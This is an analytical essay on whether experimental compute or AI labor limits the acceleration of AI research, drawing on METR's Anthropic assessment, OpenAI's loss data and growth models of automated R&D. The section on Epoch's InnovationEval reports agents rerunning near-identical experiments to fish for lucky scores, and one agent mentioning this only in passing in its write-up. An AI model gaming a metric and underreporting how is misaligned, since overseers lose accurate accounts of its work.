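New methods can still make old rules unreliable. Qiu and colleagues found that Muon needs a different rule for scaling the learning rate than AdamW does. The more a new method differs from earlier ones, the less a company can rely on what it knows about extrapolation. So x could be high for small refinements and much lower for an invention as different from existing methods as the transformer was from the LSTM.

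With a fixed stock of chips, x also has an upper limit, because a test must be large enough to show an effect. If the smallest useful test took 10^19 FLOP and the largest training run took 10^25, x could not exceed a million. Growth in x would then only postpone the bottleneck, though perhaps for a long time. If x were 100 today, it could still rise 10,000-fold, which would raise the ceiling on the pace of progress by the same factor.

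## What has happened as AI systems take over research work

Most of the evidence so far comes from years when companies added researchers and chips together, so it is a poor guide to what happens when labor grows much faster than computing power. That has begun to happen with coding agents, whose total working time at OpenAI grew much faster in mid-2026 than the stock of AI chips. This is only a rough natural experiment, because companies also bought chips and changed their training methods, and agents took over some research tasks much more than others.

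If extra researchers mostly wait for chips, the agents should have had little effect on the pace of progress. If labor can get much more out of the same chips, the pace should have risen, though by less than labor did. The CES formula with equal weights shows how much labor would have to rise to double or triple the pace of algorithmic progress without any extra compute:

| ρ | σ | Labor needed to double the pace | To triple it |
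|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.2× | 22× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 4.5× | 12× |
| 0 | 1 | 4× | 9× |

A lasting increase to more than twice the old pace would therefore count against the strongest version of the compute argument. But it would be hard to tell from a doubling whether the elasticity is closer to the value Epoch AI borrowed from manufacturing (a ρ of about −0.4) or to Davidson's preferred range of −0.2 to 0, because nobody can measure research labor precisely enough to tell 5.2-fold growth from 4-fold.

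The people who expect most from labor predicted only a modest effect this early. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year. That forecast depended on both how useful agents would become and how far labor can replace compute, so if it is wrong, that doesn't show which side is right about compute.

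### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside study comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the results, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

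The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

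METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would account for a speedup of about 1.8 times. METR called its guess substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would help most in deciding whether labor or compute limits progress. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found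 no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is evidence against an imminent shortage of compute, but outsiders cannot verify it.

Anthropic's public estimate was a little lower. In an August document, it said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The two organizations therefore disagreed less about the size of the acceleration than their public statements suggested.

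The benchmark trend has other possible explanations. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI's scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were not good enough then to explain that. Anthropic's scores sped up similarly about a year later, possibly because Anthropic was late to adopt large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capabilities sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, but could not separate the effects of reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and inference compute, which all increased within a few months.

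Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and reports that the data fit well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. On this reading, progress still accelerated, but part of the apparent doubling came from one unusually large step. A few models over one year are too little data to show which description is right. METR's argument that AI explains why progress has stayed fast relies largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

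### How much of the acceleration came from chips

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But the dispute is about experimental compute, and Anthropic may have responded to more productive researchers by giving them many more chips for experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a sensible company would buy more chips as AI agents make its researchers more productive. The argument uses a formula from Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the chips used for research and development. If agents make researchers three times as productive, each extra chip becomes more useful because there are more good experiments to run on it. At a constant price per chip, the company should then buy three times as many. Progress becomes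 three times as fast. In logarithmic terms, labor accounts for 55 percent of the gain and compute for 45 percent.

Applying this to METR's estimate splits the 80 percent attributed to AI into 44 percent for labor and 36 percent for compute, with the other 20 percent unexplained. The agents could not have produced the same acceleration with the old number of chips. One could still say that AI caused the whole 80 percent, since the company would not have wanted the extra chips without AI.

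The assumption of a constant compute price is weak, because Anthropic can get more research chips only by buying them in a tight market or by taking them from training and customers. For labor to deserve 80 percent of the credit that the two inputs share, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. In that case, a company with ten times the research labor would only about double its research compute. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic added so little compute, but that is a guess about how the company allocates its chips.

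METR's interviews, as Barlark reports them, are consistent with a growing need for compute. One researcher said the bottlenecks were now ideas and compute, no longer code. Others described trying many more experiments at once. METR still expected no significant bottleneck in experimental compute over the following twelve months. The need for compute could grow without causing such a bottleneck if Anthropic planned to keep adding chips quickly. In that case, the doubling would be weak evidence of what agents could do with a fixed stock of chips.

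Knowing how much Anthropic's experimental compute grew would resolve much of the uncertainty about what caused the acceleration. If compute grew no faster after October 2025 than before, labor probably caused most of the acceleration. If compute grew two or three times as much as usual, the increase may account for nearly half of it.

### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), released the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that AI developers use loss as a shared measure of progress. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. This means a late switch to reasoning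 models, which might explain a change in Anthropic's benchmark scores, can't explain a change in pretraining loss.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed OpenAI's figures for METR with Tom Cunningham. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same OpenAI code, which the company had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

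The sevenfold figure has a poor baseline, however, because it compares 2026 with a period when pretraining had nearly stalled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. Before that, loss dropped by 0.08, from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). That is more than the fitted line gives for three whole years. GPT-4 came out within about a year of GPT-3.5, so loss was then falling at least half as fast as it did in 2026.

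Mowshowitz also questions the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could hide some progress in the earlier period. The test collection is also small. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, worries that the shape of the curve may be an artifact, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely.

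If the acceleration is real, AI labor probably did not start it. OpenAI's agents did not match its staff in total working time until June 2026, several months after the break in the trend. Large training runs take three or four months, and the research behind them comes earlier. Humans must therefore have done most of the work behind the first improved models, though agents may have helped with the models that followed.

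gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives an explanation of this kind. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, the LessWrong user argues, and then fixed the problem. A model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, brought together two years of ordinary human research, and the company could then use computing power that it had not been able to exploit before. gw does not claim that this is certainly right, but thinks other explanations should have to beat it.

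A rough calculation shows this is plausible. Suppose loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), as in Qiu and colleagues' example, where C is training compute. With unchanged methods, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76, the level at which OpenAI says a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, would take about 37 times the compute. Two years of algorithmic progress at 2.5-fold a year would supply a factor of about 6, and a training run six times as large would supply the rest, without any unusual burst of discovery. But the result depends heavily on the exponent. If it were 0.03 instead of 0.05, the same reduction would take about 400 times the compute.

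Better data could also have contributed. Because the test consists of OpenAI's code, training on more or better code could lower the loss without making the model much better at predicting other text. Patel and Han found larger gains from data than from model recipes, but they measured benchmark scores in small models, so the same split may not apply here. OpenAI could narrow down the explanations by publishing each model's training compute and its loss on several kinds of text.

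In the post, Pachocki suggests that a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which fits the view that AI had not yet transformed pretraining research. The loss record shows that labor and compute complement each other, since progress can resume quickly when a company fixes a technical problem and has chips waiting, but it is not yet good evidence of what abundant AI labor can do.

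### From eight times the code to twice the progress

Agents speed up some research tasks far more than research as a whole. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa tried to estimate how much more research this represents.

Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that agents speed up only coding. If research output is the square root of code multiplied by the square root of other work, eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or 2.83. This result changes little with how well coding can replace other work. If the two are strong complements, researchers spend less of their time coding as it gets faster, so agents must have made coding about 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code. Researchers then have much more time for other work, and output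 rises 2.75-fold. If coding and other work are good substitutes, researchers spend more of their time coding, so a smaller speedup is enough to produce the same amount of code, and output rises 2.91-fold.

The value of the code is a larger uncertainty. Open-source developers in METR's early-2025 experiment wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for the same kind of task when they could use AI. Correcting for that would leave 4.4 times as much code, and Kwa's estimate of the gain in research output would fall to about 2-fold, after allowing for agents helping less with the most important code. Researchers may also use agents to write things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as an elaborate chart of a project's tasks. But agents probably help with more than code, and Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5-fold was for coding agents alone.

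Kwa then used Greenblatt's formula to convert researcher output into overall progress. With compute held constant, a 2.83-fold increase in labor makes progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times the labor. The doubling figure implies an exponent on labor of about 0.55 (ln 2/ln 3.5). Greenblatt put that exponent into the formula, so the calculation illustrates an assumption about compute and does not test it.

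Testing whether labor or computing power limits progress would require separate measurements of labor and progress. Measurements of labor have mostly come from surveys. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff gave a median estimate that AI had raised their output fourfold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) cites informal reports from later that year of about a 12-fold increase. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research asked what the March survey's question had been and how long people had spent answering it. In May, METR criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and for counting a missing answer as a "no".

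People can also be wrong about their own speed. The developers in METR's early-2025 experiment thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It concluded that AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

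Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the Anthropic assessment or see the redacted evidence, starts from a doubling of progress and asks how much labor it would require. Capabilities improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If each normally provides half of the improvement and training compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress must become three times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. If algorithms normally provide two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's contribution, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

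If labor and experimental compute have equal exponents, labor must increase by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to perhaps tenfold because faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner. Tenfold here means the equivalent of researchers working ten times as fast, which is worth more than a team ten times as large. Cotra's figure is close to the staff's informal estimate of 12-fold, but the agreement is weak evidence because both numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

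The following table shows the exponent on labor that each estimate would imply if compute had grown only as usual:

| Estimate of the rise in labor | Exponent if algorithmic progress is 2× as fast | If it is 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa's calculation from code, 2.83× | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| Anthropic's March survey, 4× | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Informal staff reports, 12× | 0.28 | 0.44 |

The estimates refer to different months, and agents were probably helping more by October than Kwa's spring figure suggests, which would explain the exponent above 1. The lowest exponent is close to the 0.3 implied by Douglas's remark about Gemini, while the higher ones match or exceed Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.6. If Anthropic also gave its researchers more experimental compute than usual, all of these exponents are too high. The acceleration suggests that adding labor still helps a good deal, but it has not narrowed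 the range of exponents already under debate.

### What agents do with their own chips

A company's overall pace reflects the work of both agents and people. Giving agents a whole project and a fixed supply of chips, without human help, shows more directly whether they run short of compute or ideas. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though Anthropic's researchers had seen "signs of life".

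In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an Epoch AI test called InnovationEval. They gave two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 chip-hours each and asked them to invent a better method for training a model after pretraining. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither system had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

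On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement. But its method made training much slower, and part of the gain came from steps outside the task. The figure was 15 percent after similar amounts of training time, counting only the legitimate gain, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Compute does not seem to have been the main constraint. When their progress stalled, both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described this in its working notes as fishing for better checkpoints (saved versions of the model), but mentioned the reruns only in passing in its final write-up. Extra chips would have given the models more chances to repeat these reruns. People also had to inspect every result to find out what had happened, so the agents used human labor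 as well as compute.

The models also had trouble implementing ideas. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra rebuilt part of the method and scored higher than any other model, but lower than the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. It had the right idea and the chips to test it, but lacked either the skill to make it work or the judgment to keep going. Fable 5 did not match the published result even when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper.

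This is only one task, and the comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because Epoch AI chose a human project that had already succeeded, whereas most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail. The result is also compatible with a large acceleration at Anthropic, where people choose the direction and agents do much of the building and testing. But it counts against the idea that companies could already turn spare chips into new methods just by running more agents. The agents whose training method looked promising on small models but failed on Claude Sonnet 4 had a similar weakness. They were better at raising a score than at finding something that would work in other settings.

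Testing agents at a single budget can't show how much additional compute would have helped. In July 2026, Cunningham surveyed metrics that compare agents with people at different levels of spending, according to METR's *Notes*. Suppose an agent's results improve quickly over the first $1,000 and then level off, while people given more money keep making progress. More compute would not help that agent much, because it has run out of useful things to try. If its results were still improving steadily when the money ran out, compute would be the tighter limit. InnovationEval's agents look more like the first case, but Epoch AI would have to vary the budget to be sure.

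The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each entry needs only eight H100 chips, so contestants can test many ideas. In April, METR classified the improvements by whether they came from people or agents. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, important ideas kept arriving, from the optimizer Muon in the third record to a new form of attention in the fifty-eighth. This suggests that people had not exhausted the good ideas even for one small model.

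The contest has serious limits as evidence about automated research. An agent may take an idea from papers or code it saw in training, and the public record includes only successful ideas, so nobody can count the failures behind each one. The model has only 124 million parameters, too few to show whether an improvement would work in frontier models. An agent that did well would show that labor is useful when experiments need little compute, which people who see compute as the limit do not dispute.

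### Research chips that now run agents

Agents also change how companies divide their chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Because a share can't exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less. By the end of the six months it may have been large or still small.

If the share rose from 0.1 to 10 percent, for example, about a tenth of the chips that had been available for other research went to agents. By Greenblatt's formula, a company that lost a tenth of its experimental compute would progress about 5 percent more slowly, and would need about 9 percent more labor to make up for it. At this stage, even a company that is short of chips can gain by turning some of its compute into labor.

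Moving chips from experiments to agents helps less as the agents' share grows. If AI systems did all the research labor, and the amount of labor were proportional to the chips that ran them, then by the same formula research would go fastest with 55 percent of a company's research chips running agents and 45 percent running experiments. Moving more chips to agents beyond that point would slow research down. An agent share of 1 percent could grow at most 55-fold before reaching that point, and a share of 10 percent only 5.5-fold. After that, a company that wanted more AI labor without giving up experiments would need more chips, or agents that do more research per chip.

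## How fast automated researchers could improve AI with limited compute

AI systems may eventually do all the research that people now do at AI companies. Each improvement in algorithms would then let the same chips run more or better automated researchers, which would find further improvements. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much the extra researchers can do without extra chips.

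### The feedback loop on a fixed stock of chips

Whitfill and Wu describe the loop with this equation:

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F(K_res, L)^λ

The left side is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency, A, improves. θ is a constant, and F is research effort, which the CES formula calculates from experimental compute, K_res, and research labor, L. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects new progress. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, so constant research effort brings shrinking percentage gains.

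After full automation, automated researchers supply almost all research labor. Their number is A·K_inf/c, where A is efficiency, K_inf is inference compute, and c is the compute needed to run one researcher when A = 1. If inference compute is fixed, doubling efficiency doubles labor. How this affects research effort depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and experimental compute.

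If σ is above 1, labor can replace experiments, and effort eventually doubles whenever efficiency doubles. The right side of the equation then grows like A^(φ+λ), so the growth rate keeps rising if φ + λ is greater than 1.

If σ equals 1, doubling labor multiplies effort by only 2^(1−α), where α is the weight on compute. Explosive growth then requires φ + (1−α)λ to exceed 1, a harder condition to satisfy.

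If σ is below 1, research effort approaches the ceiling set by experimental compute, and growth can keep accelerating only if φ is above 1. But in that case a human team of constant size could also have made ever faster progress without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, and Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of past progress in software and AI have not found it. So if labor and compute are complements, a speedup is possible but an explosion is almost certainly not. If labor and compute are substitutes, the outcome depends on φ and λ. Evidence from company budgets has not settled which case applies.

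### Returns to research effort

Researchers usually combine the two exponents into the returns to research effort, r = λ/(1−φ). This is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling the effort quadruples efficiency and therefore the automated workforce, so the next gains come faster. If r is 0.5, the same doubling raises efficiency by only 41 percent, and the workforce grows too slowly to keep up with the rising difficulty of research. If r is 1, workforce growth offsets the rising difficulty and progress continues at a steady rate.

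Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, which suggests acceleration, but the 90 percent intervals are wide: 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of the three include values below 1, at which the feedback loop would fade.

The averages across the subfields are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for 1−φ. If efficiency alone determines research effort, the growth rate is proportional to A^(1.40−1.01), or A^0.39. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate by 31 percent, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. The pace reaches ten times today's after about 8.5 doublings, a roughly 360-fold gain in efficiency. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an estimate of the current rate of software progress, and add up nine doublings:

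4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The result is very sensitive to r. If r were 1.1 and ideas got harder to find at the same rate, reaching the tenfold pace would take about five years and require a ten-billion-fold gain in efficiency, which may be physically impossible. The result also depends on the starting rate. If the first doubling took eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for language models up to 2023, the 17 months would become about 30.

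The average for λ also looks too high. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Whitfill and Wu assume that λ cannot exceed 1. The most likely explanation is that compute grew along with the number of researchers, and the estimate attributes the effects of both to the researchers. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold pace would take about 23 months.

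Other problems could bias estimates of r in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured labor by counting people who had published papers, which misses people in neighboring fields. Most estimates also leave out gains from post-training and scaffolding, and including them would raise r. The calculation also treats a more capable AI system as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Chan and colleagues point out that many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, in which case gains in capability would add more than the calculation implies.

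### What a compute limit does to the calculation

The 17-month result leaves compute out. The table below puts it back, using the same λ and φ, a fixed stock of chips, and equal weights on labor and compute at the moment automation is complete. It shows the pace of progress relative to the pace at that moment:

| Role of compute | After a 10× gain in efficiency | After 100× | After 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
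| No limit | 2.5 | 6.0 | 15 |
| σ = 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| σ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| σ = 0.83 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

With σ at 1, doubling labor raises research effort by only 41 percent, too little to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Once efficiency has risen 100-fold, doubling it again takes about four times as long as it did at the start. With σ at 2, progress slows at first and speeds up only when labor is abundant enough to do most of the work that compute used to do.

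Equal weights may be wrong. When σ is 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labor's elasticity. That threshold is about 1.8 with Greenblatt's elasticity of 0.55 and 1.7 with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.6. Both thresholds are near the top of the central estimates. The broadest measure of OpenAI's 2024 spending implies an elasticity of 0.28, which would require an r of about 3.6, above all three intervals.

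These figures assume that an experiment always takes the same amount of raw compute. If a company could instead test its ideas on models of a fixed capability, each test would take less compute as algorithms improved. Effective experimental compute would then be A·K_res, which would grow exactly as fast as labor. Doubling both inputs in the CES formula doubles research effort whatever σ is, so the first row of the table would apply even if labor and compute were strong complements. This is the strongest mathematical support for Davidson's view that reducing the compute needed per experiment undermines the compute argument.

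The conclusion reverses if experiments have to stay close to frontier scale, because better algorithms do not increase the number of near-frontier experiments. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, but they are unsure whether experiments do. The required size of experiments therefore matters at least as much as σ.

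The estimates of r may also be too high for a world with fixed chips because many past innovations worked best in large training runs. Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled about every 13 months for runs of a fixed size, rather than every 7. Applying the same correction to Ho and Whitfill's subfields would lower their central estimates of r from 1.2–1.9 to about 0.65–1.0.

However, applying all these corrections at once would be a mistake. If near-frontier experiments are the right measure of compute, and their number hardly changed over the past decade, the historical estimates of r already describe researchers working with a nearly fixed number of experiments. Reducing r because compute is fixed would then count that limit twice.

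A company could ease the shortage of experimental compute somewhat by moving chips from running AI researchers to running experiments. As AI researchers come to need less compute, fewer chips can supply the same labor, which frees the rest. But if half of the company's research chips ran AI researchers to begin with, this could at most double its experimental compute, a one-time gain that would also double the ceiling on research effort.

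### A threshold on Epoch's capabilities index

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if staff, data and chips all stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it does not require full automation. It occurs if the product of three numbers is greater than 1: how much research effort improves algorithms, how much improved algorithms raise capabilities, and how much improved capabilities add to research effort.

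They set the return on research effort at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capabilities with Epoch AI's benchmark index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort, or about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so on this estimate, switching to the newer model would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15 percent more productive to sustain the loop.

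A rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 percent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI had raised their output fourfold, and a 9 percent gain per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points.

Several of these inputs could be far off. The threshold is inversely proportional to the rate of algorithmic progress, on which estimates differ widely. If research inputs still triple each year, the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list would give these thresholds (in logarithmic percentages, which differ from ordinary ones mainly in the first row):

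| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly gain in efficiency | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small pretraining runs | 1.5× | 42% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier pretraining runs | 2.5× | 18% |
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining | 3× | 15% |
| Anson Ho's 2026 essay, all stages of training | 10× | 7% |

With the fastest estimate, the 9 percent gain would already exceed the threshold. But research inputs may be growing more than threefold a year now that agents do part of the work. If inputs grew fivefold a year while efficiency still tripled, the threshold would rise to about 23 percent.

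The average of 9 percent per point is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their gains, and labor is only part of research effort. With Greenblatt's elasticity of 0.55, a fourfold rise in labor would raise research effort about 2.1-fold, or 5 percent per point. But recent gains could be above average, because AI systems went from being barely useful to writing most of the code during this period. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 19 percent per point.

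Spending gives another way to estimate the gain. Cunningham and colleagues cite older work implying that one more index point makes a set of AI researchers as productive as a set 15 to 30 percent larger. Multiplying that increase by the share of the research budget spent on inference gives the effect on total research effort. If the increase is 30 percent, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15 percent threshold. If it is 15 percent, even spending the whole budget would barely reach the threshold. No company publishes the share it spends on inference, and the older work covers different tasks and earlier models, so these estimates are mostly useful for identifying what to measure.

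Two of the paper's authors, Whitfill and Cunningham, called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft in a METR note. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks they considered, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is stronger evidence that the loop is getting stronger than that it is still well below the threshold.

### Better algorithms that need larger training runs

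The threshold assumes that better algorithms are as useful as more training compute, so that a company could keep improving its models without ever training on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues also consider an extreme case in which this fails:

C = min(A, T)·T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms, and T is training compute. If T is 100 and A is 25, C is 2,500. Raising A to 100 quadruples C to 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 leaves C at 10,000, or T^2, because the training runs are too small to benefit from the better algorithms.

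In this model, automated researchers could make discoveries very quickly while the company's models hardly improved. The discoveries would accumulate as methods for future training runs. When the company later doubled its training compute, capability would quadruple, because the larger run would also make more of these methods usable. So progress would depend on the supply of chips even if experiments needed no compute.

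The formula is deliberately extreme, since researchers with fixed compute could look for methods that suit the compute they have. But the limit it describes would remain even if researchers could extrapolate perfectly from small experiments. A company might know exactly which method would work with 100 times its training compute and still be unable to use it.

### Work that has to happen in sequence

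Adding researchers helps only if they can work at the same time. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and then repeat the process. Standard growth models have no such limit, so in them enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast.

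AI research has two kinds of sequential steps. In a training run, each calculation needs the result of the one before, so more chips allow more runs but cannot shorten each run indefinitely. Researchers also need to learn from one another's results before choosing sensible next steps. Automated researchers may find this much easier than people do, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share complete records of their work. But copies of one model also tend to overlook the same things. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr.

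He uses the term "parallelization technology" for anything that lets more researchers work usefully at once, such as software for coordinating teams of agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual conditions for an explosion still apply. If it improves more slowly than the supply grows but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress permanently faster without making it accelerate forever, so an r above 1 is not enough to predict an explosion.

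There is little evidence on which case applies. In a METR test that Cunningham and colleagues cite, agents found cheap improvements in the NanoGPT contest at first, but their results roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of labor for each 1 percent speedup. The agents' curve came from a single run and shows the returns to spending more on one project, which may differ from the returns to a large, well-coordinated team. Trammell proposes giving progressively larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time to see when additional agents start duplicating work.

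Training time is the most obvious obstacle to the 17-month calculation. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, but in the calculation the third doubling of efficiency takes only 2.6 months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. By the end, if a model took three months to train, its methods would be about 100 times less efficient than the latest ones when training finished.

Companies could respond by training for less time. After a 360-fold gain in efficiency, a training run that used to take three months could reach the same capability in about six hours. But a company that used the entire gain to save time would end up with a model no more capable than before. Chan and colleagues also suggest repeatedly improving an existing model through post-training, which avoids the long initial run, though they are unsure how far this could go.

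Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out how a minimum cycle time would affect the growth of AI capability. He calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. Suppose the first generation takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations would then fit into six months, and capability could in principle rise without limit in that time. But if no generation can take less than a week, generations stop getting shorter after about five and a half months. If each generation doubles capability, growth from then on is exponential and extremely fast, with capability doubling every week but never becoming infinite.

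Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink to zero, and therefore considers growth toward infinity much harder to achieve than standard equations imply. The 17-month calculation uses such an equation, and if continued it would fit infinitely many doublings of efficiency into about 19 months. A minimum generation time would prevent that, but not a very large acceleration. Growth could also keep speeding up with a fixed generation time if each generation brought a bigger improvement than the last.

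### More chips from revenue and better hardware

The stock of chips is held fixed in the discussion so far, but better AI can also increase it. A company with better models earns more, attracts more investment and buys more chips. AI systems can also help design chips and improve the factories that make them.

Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of such loops add up, so several loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration can do so together. A 9 percent gain per index point, against a threshold of 15 percent, gives the research loop a strength of about 0.6. Other loops would have to supply the remaining 0.4. By the paper's formula, extra training compute alone would supply this if each index point raised the company's output by about 6 percent and spending on chips rose in proportion.

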